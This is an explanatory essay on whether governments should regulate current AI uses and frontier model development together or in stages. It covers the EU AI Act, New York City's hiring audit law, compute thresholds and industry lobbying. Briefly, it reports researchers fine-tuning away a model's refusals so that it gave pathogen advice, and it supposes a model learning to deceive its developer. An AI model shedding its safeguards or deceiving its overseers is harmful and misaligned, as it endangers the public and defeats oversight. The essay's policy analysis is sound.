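# Regulating Current AI Uses and Frontier Model Development: Together or in Stages

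## What would be regulated, and in what orders?

Governments can regulate artificial intelligence at two points. Use regulation sets rules for what an AI system does and who uses it, in fields such as hiring, credit, medicine or synthetic media. Frontier regulation sets rules for how companies develop, test, secure and release frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available at the time. A government may adopt one kind of regulation, both or neither, and if it wants both, it has to decide which comes first.

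Rules on current AI uses and rules on frontier models address different risks. A hiring tool can discriminate even if it runs on ordinary software. Toner and Fist, who summarised a series of expert workshops on frontier rules in 2023, pointed out that algorithmic discrimination, disinformation and job displacement mostly do not arise from the most advanced systems, so a government that regulated only the frontier would miss them. Frontier rules are meant to address dangerous capabilities, which rules on hiring do not cover. These are abilities of a model that could cause severe harm at scale, such as helping someone to mount a cyberattack or make a biological weapon.

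The set of frontier models also changes constantly, as Sexton (2026) stressed in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, a memo for the US think tank Third Way that counted seven such models in May 2026, one from each of seven companies. Legislators must therefore choose, as Toner and Fist explained, between defining frontier models as whatever is at the cutting edge at the time and defining them as any model above a fixed level of risk. A fixed level would eventually cover models far behind the state of the art, but a moving definition could exempt last year's models while people are still using them.

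### One hiring decision, three firms

Suppose a developer trains a general-purpose model, which can do many tasks and be built into other firms' products. A software firm uses the model to build a tool that ranks job applicants by their CVs. A retailer buys the tool and interviews the applicants ranked near the top. The European Union's AI Act covers all three firms in one law, so it is a convenient example of how duties can be divided among them.

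The retailer's duties come from use regulation. The Act lists CV sorting by software as a high-risk use, one that needs special safeguards because it can affect people's safety or rights. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the retailer must follow the tool's instructions, assign a competent person with real authority to oversee it, and check that any data the retailer feeds in are relevant and representative. It must also keep the tool's logs for at least six months and tell applicants that the tool is helping to decide about them. If the retailer has reason to think that the tool presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must stop using the tool and alert the maker and the regulator.

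Use regulation also binds the software firm, but most of the firm's compliance work comes before the sale. According to the European Commission, the firm must assess and reduce the tool's risks, use good data, build in logging and human oversight, and make the tool accurate and secure. It must also document the tool so that a regulator can check all this, and keep monitoring it once customers have it.

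According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, every developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. Developers whose models match or exceed the most advanced ones must also test them (including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave), reduce what the Act calls systemic risks, report serious incidents and guard the models against theft. Only these extra duties are strictly frontier regulation, because the basic ones also apply to many models well behind the frontier.

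The layers of regulation overlap little. The developer's tests for systemic risks, such as whether the model could help someone write malware, do not show whether the retailer's ranking treats women fairly, and the retailer's logs, however complete, do not reveal those risks. The layers are connected by documentation. The developer must tell downstream firms about the model's intended tasks, its technical design and the origin of its training data, because a software firm that knows nothing about the underlying model cannot properly assess its own tool. Adjusting the model does not usually make the software firm a model developer. The Commission treats it as one only if the modification takes more than one-third of the computation used in the original training.

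Other governments regulate only one part of this chain. New York City's Local Law 144, enforced by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), places all its duties on the employer and none on the tool's vendor. According to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), an employer may use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The auditor calculates the rate at which the tool selects people of each sex and ethnic group, then divides each rate by that of the most selected group to get an "impact ratio". If the tool selects 40 percent of men and 30 percent of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.75. California's SB 53 regulates the other end of the chain and binds only the developer, which must publish a safety framework and report critical incidents, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate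 Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

Some products can fall outside both rules on models and rules on uses. Sexton gives the example of agentic systems, which let a model operate a computer on its own. These systems pose risks that the model alone does not. Rules on models do not cover them, and a list of high-risk uses covers them only when someone uses them for a listed purpose.

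### The legal vocabulary

Lawyers distinguish rules that work before the fact from rules that work after it. Local Law 144 works before the fact, because an employer may not use a tool without an audit. A rejected applicant who suspects discrimination relies on an after-the-fact rule, the city's Human Rights Law, and takes the claim to a different agency. The audit law does not require an employer to drop a tool that scores badly; DCWP leaves that to anti-discrimination law. A legislator has to know what to check to write a before-the-fact rule. An after-the-fact rule needs less foresight, but it suits harms that a court can remedy, unlike the release of a pathogen.

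Most frontier rules identify the developers they cover with a compute threshold, a number of arithmetic operations in training above which the duties apply. The EU presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, while California and New York chose 10²⁶, ten times as many. Toner and Fist argued that the count is easy to measure and, for a given type of model, tracks capability closely. They added that a threshold spares small firms, since the largest training runs of 2023 cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. They also warned that new methods might reach the same capability with less computation, and that developers might game the count, much as some bank customers split large payments to stay under the $10,000 level at which American banks must report them.

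A developer whose model exceeds the EU's threshold may argue that the model is not among the most capable, and the Commission may designate a model below the threshold. The threshold also covers more models over time. Sexton, citing the research group Epoch AI, gives a count of at least 30 models above 10²⁵ by June 2025 and a projection of 357 by 2030. A model can exceed such a threshold without anyone having found it dangerous, because the threshold measures how large a model is.

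Preemption, in which a federal law displaces state laws on the same matter, affects the order of regulation in the United States because the states moved first. Congress had tried and failed to impose a moratorium on state AI laws before California enacted SB 53, according to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025). Sexton argues that only the federal government can hold developers to one standard across the country, and that the states' earlier laws make such a standard harder to write.

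A law's date can refer to its adoption, when a vote or signature makes the text law; its application, when its duties begin to bind; or its enforcement, when an authority starts to check compliance and punish violations. New York City adopted Local Law 144 in 2021, applied it from 1 January 2023 and promised to enforce it from 5 July 2023. The state comptroller audited the enforcing agency's work and in December 2025 called it "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the agency had found one problem in 32 published bias audits, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems in the same set. Three-quarters of the staff's test calls to the city hotline about hiring tools never reached the agency.

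### Two questions about timing

Arguments about timing often treat two questions as one. The first is whether to regulate uses and frontier development together or in stages, and the second is whether to act before or after tests or a real incident confirm a dangerous capability. An official who wants hiring rules now and frontier rules later may think dangerous capabilities are speculative, or may think they are real and imminent but lack the staff to write two good laws at once. A few imaginary legislatures illustrate why answering one question doesn't settle the other.

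| | Frontier rules before confirmation | Frontier rules after confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| Together | Passes one act on hiring tools and model developers, relying on forecasts | Waits for a test or an incident, then passes one act on both |
| In stages, uses first | Regulates hiring this year and developers two years later, still relying on forecasts | Regulates hiring this year, and developers only once a test shows a dangerous capability |
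| In stages, frontier first | Regulates developers this year, relying on forecasts, and hiring later | Regulates developers as soon as a test shows a dangerous capability, and hiring after that |

The evidence dilemma is the choice between acting on thin evidence, which may lead to the wrong action, and waiting for strong evidence, which may take too long. California's legislators acted without waiting for a catastrophe, citing concerns about AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

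With that question set aside, four orders remain:

- Uses first: the government regulates hiring, credit or medicine and leaves frontier development for later.
- Frontier first: the government regulates developers and lets existing law, such as the law on discrimination, deal with uses in the meantime.
- Both at once: the government adopts use regulation and frontier regulation together, in one law or in parallel.
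- Neither until more is known: the government relies on the laws it already has and gathers evidence.

A government can also end up with an order it never chose. The EU adopted its rules on uses and models in a single act, and the duties of model developers applied from August 2025. An amendment of July 2026 then delayed the duties for employment tools from August 2026 to December 2027, the National Law Review reports. The EU is therefore regulating frontier models 28 months before hiring tools.

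Frontier regulation can itself come in stages. In 2023 Toner and Fist sorted possible duties by how ready they were. They thought a government could immediately start a register where developers reported the size, training data and test results of their largest models. Security requirements were nearly as ready, because standards from other software already existed. They judged it too early to mandate tests for dangerous capabilities, since experts had not agreed on which tests to run. On this view, a small reporting duty makes waiting useful because the agency that keeps the register learns enough to write stricter rules later, or to decide against them.

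### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at Aston University in England, described the difficulty behind all of these choices in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Early in a technology's life, people can still change it easily, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they know the harms, firms have invested in the technology and customers have come to rely on it, so "control has become costly and slow" (Collingridge, quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

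Collingridge thought control was still possible, though he put little faith in better forecasts. As Genus and Stirling reconstruct his advice, he favoured decisions that people can correct, which meant keeping alternatives open, choosing options with low fixed costs, and continuing to look for mistakes afterwards. He also listed signs that a technology would be hard to correct, including long lead times, heavy capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure. Frontier development shows at least two of these signs, since developers train their models on costly clusters of advanced chips in large data centres. A hiring tool shows fewer, and the retailer can cancel its licence, though this would be harder once it has dismissed the recruiters who used to read the CVs.

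Collingridge's advice about decisions also applies to regulations. China issued rules on "deep synthesis", its term for synthetic media, on 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Neuillé (2025), in *“The Chicken Or The Egg” Of AI Regulation*, treats the episode as a warning, because the rules were out of date almost at once and the regulator had to bring in new ones, which took effect the following August. The episode looks better by Collingridge's standard, because the regulator acted early, misjudged the technology and corrected its mistake within nine months.

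Later scholars have doubted that the dilemma is as strict as it sounds. *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) questions the three assumptions behind it, which concern time, knowledge and power. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, tests the dilemma against several decades of environmental and safety regulation and finds that risks were often brought under control after a technology had spread. Americans cut pollution from cars after millions of dirty ones were already on the road. Engineers made aviation very safe without being able to predict every failure, because they built in redundant safeguards and a small number of competent organisations ran the systems. Control was harder where scientists had only just discovered how a harm arose, where the harm depended on how people behaved, or where the technology was broad and poorly defined.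 The article puts artificial intelligence in the last group.

It also separates knowledge of a risk from the means to control it, which Collingridge joined, and hiring tools and frontier models differ on both. Discrimination in hiring is an old harm, and an auditor can easily calculate an impact ratio. The difficulty is overseeing so many employers, and New York's inspectors missed most of the possible problems in just 32 published audits. With frontier models, the regulator has only a handful of companies to watch, and the greater difficulty has been understanding the risks. In 2023 experts disagreed about when, or whether, the feared harms would come. Some of that knowledge has since arrived. Sexton notes that by May 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were restricting access to their latest models because the models were so effective at cyber offence and defence. Frontier developers may also become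 harder to watch. Toner and Fist warned that heavy rules on large chip clusters could push developers towards scattered or less advanced chips, which would be much harder to track.

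## Why regulate uses and frontier models at the same time?

Hiring tools and frontier models are hard to control for different reasons, but three American law professors opposed regulating them through separate laws passed at separate times. In *The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, Tokson, Arbel and Lin (2024) responded to a public dispute between two camps, one worried about present harms such as discrimination and lost privacy, the other about advanced AI escaping human control. Each camp treated the other's cause as a rival for attention. The professors argued that present and future harms call for some of the same regulatory instruments, that legislators can amend an early law when new dangers appear, and that each concern attracts supporters whom the other would not.

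In *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law review article behind the essay, Arbel, Tokson and Lin argued that governments should oversee AI as a technology, from design and training to deployment, as well as its particular applications. A firm might need a licence before developing a new system or applying AI in a new context. This plan goes further than frontier regulation because it would also cover small and old models. It also goes further than passing a hiring law and a frontier law in the same session, and some objections to it do not apply to that more modest approach.

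### Instruments that serve both purposes

Their main example of a tool that serves both kinds of regulation is red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. A team that checks whether a chatbot produces toxic text also learns how it behaves in unfamiliar situations, how easily users can manipulate it and how much dangerous information it contains. Screening systems before release would also give officials a chance to notice dangerous ones while looking for ordinary faults. The professors also rely on liability. A company that has to pay when its self-driving car hits someone has a reason to test more carefully, and the lawsuits alert the public to badly designed products.

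The overlap is large for chatbots and small for hiring tools. An auditor under New York City's law needs only records of who applied and whom the tool selected. Arbel and colleagues describe a very different test, in which MIT researchers had participants ask a Meta language model how to obtain live 1918 influenza virus in order to release it. The model refused. The researchers then spent about $200 on extra training that removed the safeguards, and the altered model gave step-by-step advice.

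A bias test and a bioweapons test have little in common. The bias auditor measures an average over many ordinary decisions, while the MIT researchers were looking for one dangerous answer from a model that someone had tampered with, and judging that answer takes a biologist. The tests also need different rules on secrecy. Applicants benefit when employers publish their impact ratios, but Arbel and colleagues want courts to be very careful about putting certain benchmark results and model outputs in public filings.

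The professors could accept all this, because they expected a licensing authority to check different things in different systems, such as safety, accuracy or non-discrimination. Their proposal depends more on shared legal powers than on a shared method. An agency that can inspect a model before release, demand its documentation and delay its deployment can use those powers against either kind of harm. Arbel has since proposed something similar, a government right to pause AI. AI Frontiers' *Yonathan Arbel* presents this right, together with taxation, as a way to address issues "from inequality to catastrophic risk". The argument for shared powers works for general-purpose models but is much weaker for a hiring tool that runs on ordinary software, because there is no frontier developer to inspect.

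Liability connects the two problems only loosely. The law professor Margot Kaminski points out in Lawfare's *The Developing Law of AI Regulation* that AI harms are difficult to litigate because they tend to occur at scale, are hard to trace to a cause and may not have happened yet. Arbel and colleagues concede much of this, arguing that lawsuits alone will not be enough. Lawsuits also deter poorly when the losses would far exceed everything the developer owns, as in an engineered pandemic.

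### Uses that nobody can list

General-purpose models are a separate reason for regulating at both levels. Jeremie Harris, co-founder of the AI security firm Gladstone AI, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that nobody could count the uses of a system like ChatGPT, which people might apply to health care one day and space exploration the next. According to the transcript on openparliament.ca, he called regulating such a model use by use a "losing game of whac-a-mole". He argued that the more extreme risks came from the model itself, so the law had to regulate the model. He thought other risks still needed rules on applications, and that the two approaches were complementary.

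Arbel and colleagues add that developers cannot make users stick to a model's intended purpose. Users downloaded BERT, a popular language model, 38 million times in February 2024, and people can run a language model on a home computer without leaving a trace. This problem applies mainly to models that anyone can download. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can monitor how customers use it and cut off their access.

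Harris makes a good argument against a law that regulates only listed uses. The same argument is a problem for the licensing proposal, because if nobody can count the contexts in which people will apply a model, no agency can approve each of them in advance. It also doesn't show that a government should regulate uses and frontier models at the same time, since a government could need both sets of rules and still write them five years apart.

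The need for documentation is a better reason to regulate both at the same time. If the law binds the maker of a hiring tool years before it binds the developer of the underlying model, the toolmaker must assess a product it cannot fully examine. But this argument supports requiring basic transparency from all model developers, not placing extra duties on those at the frontier.

### Early rules as groundwork

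The claim that early rules prepare the way for later ones supports regulating in stages at least as strongly as regulating both at once. If legislators can amend a hiring law once models become dangerous, they can start with the hiring law. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* argues similarly that focusing on present concerns, such as the military misuse of AI, would also counter longer-term risks.

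American states extend old laws to AI. *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025), a review for the non-profit Future of Privacy Forum, found that no state enacted a new stand-alone law on high-risk AI decisions in 2025, and that the substantive duties which did appear came through existing laws. Most of these extended a law to a closely related subject, for example from data privacy to automated decisions about consumers. Extending a hiring law to frontier models would be a much larger change. New York City's audit law for hiring tools places no duty on model developers, so a legislator who wanted to add tests for bioweapons risks would in effect be writing a new law.

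Legislators can also amend laws to remove rules. Utah narrowed its generative AI law in 2025 to cover only high-risk dealings with consumers. Colorado went further in 2026 and replaced its broad law on high-risk systems before the old law took effect, according to *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), an overview by Engine, a group that lobbies for startups.

Tokson and colleagues would include powers in the first AI law that would be useful later. If that law required the government to screen models before release, officials would already be in place when a dangerous model arrived. But such a law would regulate model development as well as uses, so this groundwork comes from regulating both at once. An ordinary law on AI in hiring would not provide it.

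### Overloaded regulators and united opponents

A broad law also needs a regulator with specialists in everything it covers, which could include hiring, medicine, synthetic media and frontier models. New York City's consumer agency had trouble enforcing a law on just one use. Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, thought that legislatures and regulators lacked the technical knowledge to turn public demands into legal requirements for AI.

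Their remedy was to have governments require AI companies to buy oversight from private regulators. (Clark works for Anthropic, which would be one of the buyers.) Two states have since moved some way in this direction. Engine reports that Illinois will require third-party audits of frontier developers from 2028, and that Virginia has ordered a study of independent organisations that would assess AI systems. Private auditors would relieve an overstretched agency, but the companies they check would be paying them, so the agency would still need enough expertise to tell a good audit from a bad one. Governments could also split the work, leaving AI in hiring to labour regulators and frontier models to a small specialist office. That would ease the overload but lose some of the savings that Arbel and colleagues expected from a single system.

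Those savings were supposed to begin in the legislature, because Arbel and colleagues feared that separate laws for each risk might be "prohibitively difficult, costly, or time-consuming" to enact. In American states, broad laws were harder to pass. Gluck and colleagues found that industry groups and free-market advocates opposed broad frameworks in 2025, while narrow rules on particular sectors and uses won support from both parties. Connecticut's Senate passed its broad bill only after reducing it mainly to transparency, and even that version did not become law. In *State Technology Policy Report 2025*, Brennen, Mohammed and colleagues (2025) counted dozens of comprehensive bills against algorithmic discrimination that year, all of which failed.

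These bills mostly covered many uses of AI without regulating frontier development, so they are better evidence about the effects of broad coverage than about combining the two kinds of regulation. Connecticut, however, passed a narrowed bill in 2026 with provisions on both. Separate laws also face opposition. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, objects that definitions and companies' duties vary from state to state, as Jones (2026) reports in *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*. Still, combining a hiring law with a frontier law gives employers and model developers a reason to fight the same bill.

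Tokson and colleagues hoped that a broad coalition would outweigh such opposition. People who care little about discrimination might support a comprehensive law because they fear a catastrophe, and people who care little about catastrophe might support it because of discrimination. Their law review article compares this to climate change, where people who recognise present damage such as extreme weather are also likely to recognise the long-term danger. The research they cite supports only the link from present experience to wider concern, not the reverse. The analogy is also loose, because greenhouse gases cause both the present and the future damage, whereas seeing a biased hiring tool teaches people very little about the risk from pathogens.

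Research on AI messages suggests the same one-way pattern. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, they argue that warnings about extinction have not produced sustained public mobilisation, while concern rises when people hear about harms close to home, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. If they are right, campaigners for frontier rules have more to gain from the public's present worries than campaigners for hiring rules have to gain from fear of extinction.

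### Does talk of catastrophe distract from present harm?

Some critics hold that fear of catastrophe draws attention away from people whom AI is already harming. In June 2023 an editorial in *Nature* told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The philosopher Huw Price, who argues against the editorial in *Big bang, low bar*, quotes its conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023) had made a similar appeal a month earlier in *No need to wait for the future*, after the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton warned about the technology's dangers. They said experts had been describing AI's present risks for years.

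BMJ's *Beyond the robot apocalypse* (2024) explains how fear of human extinction might distract people from current problems. Misinformation and lost privacy look trivial by comparison, so people stop taking them seriously. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, Britain's House of Lords held that apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues. Arbel and colleagues reject the idea that the two concerns compete, but they accuse OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, of acknowledging catastrophic risks while lobbying against much regulation in the short term.

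Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether these narratives draw public attention away from those harms. They registered their hypotheses in advance and ran three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first used 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. They recruited all the participants through Prolific, a service that finds people for paid surveys, and balanced the samples by gender and ideology.

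Participants in one group read five news headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a threat to human existence. Other groups read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the headlines would differ only in content. Participants then rated statements about existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. Depending on the study, they judged whether AI was capable of causing each outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how significant it would be.

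In the third study, which used all three measures, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. They rated the impact of the two about equally. Reading headlines about existential threats raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause them by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The same headlines did not lower concern about immediate harms, as they should have if the distraction claim were true. In the first study they raised it slightly, by 0.18 points on the capability measure. In the third the rise was smaller and no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of hypotheses.

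One contrary result came from the second study, where people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed significance after the correction. The larger third study found a rise of 0.11 points, which could easily be chance. Its published figures imply a margin of error from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so a small distraction effect remains possible, but one as large as in the second study looks unlikely. The results may differ partly because participants in the second study rated one statement of each kind, while those in the third rated them all.

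*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, took the experiments as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes, more cautiously, told the University of Zurich's news service that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones. Participants read five headlines in one sitting, which is little exposure compared with years of news coverage. More importantly, a participant can rate one risk highly without rating another lower, while a legislative committee that spends an afternoon on frontier models cannot spend the same afternoon on AI in hiring. The experiments therefore provide almost no evidence about how legislators and their staff divide their time, though they are good evidence about what people worry about.

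### What state legislatures did with their time

Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) report in *Mapping AI Policy* that American states considered more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150. They complain that the media call everything from deepfake rules to rules on rogue AI "AI legislation". Gluck and colleagues sorted a narrower set of 210 bills that could affect private companies. Bills on frontier and foundation models (large general-purpose models) made up 2.9 percent, and a separate AI safety category made up 5.4 percent. High-risk automated decisions accounted for 11.7 percent, employment for 9.6 percent and health for 8.8 percent.

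State AI legislation again focused mainly on uses in 2026. Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, counted 109 new state AI laws by 1 July. Legislators had introduced more than 100 bills on companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner, and enacted 14. They had also passed at least six laws restricting health insurers' use of AI. Only a handful of states introduced frontier bills like the laws California and New York enacted in 2025. By October, Illinois had become the third state with a frontier law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

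There were so few frontier bills that they are unlikely to have crowded out use regulation in general. Broad laws against algorithmic discrimination are a more difficult case, because they collapsed in the same two years that frontier laws advanced, as the distraction claim would predict. Brennen and colleagues suggest that the collapse was at least partly due to the Trump administration's opposition to diversity, equity and inclusion programmes, which made discrimination a harder subject for state legislators. Colorado's law also faced a federal lawsuit, which the Justice Department joined.

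A count of bills also gives each one equal weight, although one contested frontier bill can take up more of a committee's year than ten uncontroversial chatbot bills. The records of individual legislatures help show whether one body can pass both kinds. California and New York each enacted a frontier law and a companion chatbot law in 2025. By June 2026, New York's Senate had also passed a broad bill against algorithmic discrimination, with independent audits of high-risk systems, and sent it to the Assembly.

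## Why start with one of them?

A legislature may want to start with one kind of law even if it could pass both in one year, as California and New York did. Its staff may have time to write only one good law, or its members may believe that only one kind would work. Most people in this debate argue that one kind of rule is workable or urgent and the other premature or misguided, which implies an order, but few propose a timetable.

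### The case for uses

Much of the law on harmful uses already exists. An employer who turns away applicants because of their sex breaks discrimination law whether a manager or a program makes the choice. In *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, written on behalf of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), Perault (2025) argued that the laws on fraud, civil rights, consumer protection and competition contain no exception for AI. He wrote that governments should enforce those laws and tailor any new ones to risks for which they have evidence. Enforcement might take money, because prosecutors may need technical training and agencies may need to share what they learn. But it could begin at once, before anyone has defined a frontier model.

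Perault also pointed out that American lawmakers have historically put no duties on the protocols that carry web pages and email, and have instead held people responsible for how they use them. Similarly, if someone attacks a neighbour with a hammer, the law punishes the attacker and does not regulate how hammers are made.

The same AI model can be harmless in one ordinary use and harmful in another. The model inside a retailer's hiring tool might also write its job adverts and answer customers' questions about deliveries. A wrong answer about a delivery is a nuisance, but a biased ranking of applicants can deny someone a job. A rule on hiring applies only where the second kind of harm can occur.

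Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI startups, so it stands to gain if they face fewer rules. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reports that political committees backed by the firm and by OpenAI were spending heavily on the 2026 elections to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who promoted them. This doesn't refute Perault, but his version of starting with uses requires very little of a legislature, which might follow his advice by funding some prosecutors and passing no AI law.

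a16z has since changed its position slightly. According to its podcast *How Should AI Be Regulated*, with Perault and two colleagues, policymakers should concentrate on harmful uses until they better understand AI's marginal risks, meaning the risks it adds to those of existing tools such as search engines. This makes regulating uses a first stage. In *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*, the firm also accepted government testing of models for national security risks and a federal requirement that developers publish basic facts about their models.

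### Koonin's doubts about controlling development

Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, separates the two for a different reason. Koonin, a physicist at Stanford's Hoover Institution and a former US under secretary for science, accepts that rules on AI in hiring, lending, medicine and policing are feasible and already under way. He doubts that governments can control the development of more capable models. In his view, speaking of "regulating AI" as one project makes development rules look as practical as use rules.

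Koonin's main objection is that inspectors would have nothing to inspect. The International Atomic Energy Agency can visit enrichment plants and count uranium. Bioweapons are harder to detect, but their makers may need to order DNA from a company that can screen its orders. He considers AI the hardest of the three to inspect. From the outside, a training run on rented computers looks like weather forecasting, and a finished model is a file that anyone can copy in seconds.

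Koonin also expects governments to cheat. They have repeatedly fallen short of their promises on greenhouse gases, and a country that held back on AI would give up military as well as economic strength. Even an honest government would struggle to keep a promise to limit AI, because its citizens would have to forgo better cancer diagnosis and higher crop yields. Koonin expects doctors and farmers to object to such limits, though few of them would have objected to limits on nuclear weapons.

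These are good reasons to doubt that governments could cap AI's capabilities worldwide, but they count for much less against a law that makes a developer in San Francisco test its models and report incidents, because the regulator knows where to find the company. Koonin largely accepts this. He would require developers operating in the United States to document their models' capabilities, safety tests and incidents for a government body, and he sees merit in examiners who work with developers continuously and can demand changes, as bank examiners do. He opposes making release conditional on a formal safety test, which he thinks would fail because models have so many uses and change so quickly. He also warns that a developer could escape a strict supervisor by moving abroad or publishing its model, whereas a bank depends on its charter and access to the central bank.

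Someone with a credit card can rent enough computing power to train a capable model, but not a frontier one, so Koonin goes too far when he writes that a bedroom can serve as an AI laboratory. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) puts the cost of frontier systems at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars and counts five to ten American firms that could produce them.

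His paper contains a more practical reason to start with uses, though he draws a different conclusion from it. He observes that Americans who resist AI mostly object to how others use it, in hiring, policing or the media, and to the energy it consumes. They seldom object to their country's lead in developing it. A first AI law will therefore probably win more support from voters if it covers hiring than if it covers frontier development.

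### Harms that begin before any use

Some harms begin with the developer, before any customer has used the model. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a company that guards an important algorithm badly, so that a foreign government steals it and builds its own powerful models. The danger is realistic. *A Playbook for AI Policy* (Whitaker 2024) cites a former Google engineer who was arrested in March 2024, accused of taking more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI work. Rules on the use of AI in hiring or medicine would not prevent this kind of theft.

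A developer might also use a powerful model only inside the company, leaving no outside customers to regulate. Or a model might learn to deceive people during training. Its eventual users would have little chance of noticing and might be the ones deceived, so it would make little sense to place the safety duties on them. And once a developer has openly released a model, a regulator can punish the misuse it discovers but can't recall the copies.

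Those who would regulate uses first have some replies. Stealing trade secrets is already a crime. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that a use rule could cover some internal deployment, such as a developer using its own model to trade on financial markets. Koonin would put more effort into defence, by protecting critical infrastructure and getting countries to screen DNA orders for dangerous sequences. Screening would hinder a would-be bioterrorist no matter which model had given the advice. Whitaker, who wants oversight of the largest models, also supports screening.

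These replies cover only part of the problem. Punishing the thief doesn't recover the algorithm, and Koonin himself warns that AI may help people design pathogens that screening databases fail to recognise. Screening also does nothing about a model that deceives its own developer. The hammer comparison fails for the same reason. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI developer Anthropic, instead compares frontier models with cars, aeroplanes and drugs, which can kill many people if their makers design them badly. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he points out that governments regulate how companies make those products.

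### Use rules can be the heavier burden

Perault argues that rules on developers would hurt startups, which can't afford dozens of lawyers. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that broad use rules can cost more in total, because they bind every business that uses AI as well as the few that build it. Their example is HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill that would have required developers, distributors and larger business users to write risk plans and impact assessments for any AI system that could materially affect someone's access to jobs, banking, insurance, health care or education.

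The difficulty was that the bill's definition of a decision included small choices on the way to the final one. If a company advertised a vacancy on social media, the site's algorithm would choose who saw the advert and so affect who got the job. The company might then have to write an impact assessment for having posted it. The same could happen if a manager used a chatbot to draft the job description. Ball and Ramakrishnan worry that companies would respond by leaving every decision about AI to senior management, even though useful applications tend to come from many people experimenting.

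Their criticism applies to broad laws on many uses. It hardly weakens the case for a narrow law on one use, and it doesn't affect Perault's plan to enforce existing laws. But it does show that a government can't assume that starting with uses is the lighter option.

### The case for the frontier

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) was an influential early proposal for frontier rules, written by more than twenty researchers, some of them at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It gave three reasons why frontier models needed their own rules. Dangerous capabilities could appear without warning, and even the developer might not notice them. Nobody knew how to reliably prevent misuse of a model once it was in wide use. A model could also spread quickly, through publication or theft, beyond the reach of its safeguards.

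The group did not think the models then in use were dangerous enough to threaten public safety on a large scale. They defined frontier models as those that *could* have capabilities that dangerous, because many of the precautions they proposed apply before anyone knows whether a model has them. They wanted governments to help set safety standards, require developers to register and report, and enforce compliance, possibly with licences. They also wrote that the risks of current systems "should be urgently addressed", and did not propose delaying other rules.

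In October 2024, Anthropic's *The case for targeted regulation* urged governments to act within eighteen months. It noted that the best score on one test of real programming problems had risen from about 2 percent to 49 percent in a year. Anthropic preferred rules on the model to rules on each use because, as Jeremie Harris told the Canadian committee, nobody can list the uses of a general chatbot. The company allowed that distinctions by use might make more sense for business products. It added that the underlying model was the easiest to track because training one takes so much money and so many scarce chips.

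Anthropic has its own interest in this. It develops frontier models, and the essay offered its internal safety policy as a prototype for regulation. A law built on that policy would cost Anthropic less than a rival without a similar one, while rules on uses would burden the businesses that buy its models. But Anthropic would also have to meet the duties it was asking for. Amodei went further in June 2026 and proposed letting the government block the release of a dangerous model. For applications of AI such as new medicines, he worries more that regulation will slow progress than that it will miss important risks. Anthropic, like Andreessen Horowitz, is putting money behind its view, and Amodei promised "substantial financial backing" for its legislative proposals.

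Whitaker had proposed a similar division of labour in July 2024, writing for the Manhattan Institute, a think tank that favours free markets. His chief concern was national security. He wanted the government to require safety evaluations of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and to raise that threshold if a generation of larger models proved harmless. He thought most narrow AI, such as software that recognises faces or looks for breast cancer, could remain largely unregulated. Existing regulators could deal with narrow systems that gave medical, financial or legal advice.

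He made two exceptions, proposing to ban sexual deepfakes made without the subject's consent and to require disclosure of AI in political advertising. Both rules govern how AI is used. A small model can produce a convincing fake, so oversight of the largest models would not have addressed either problem.

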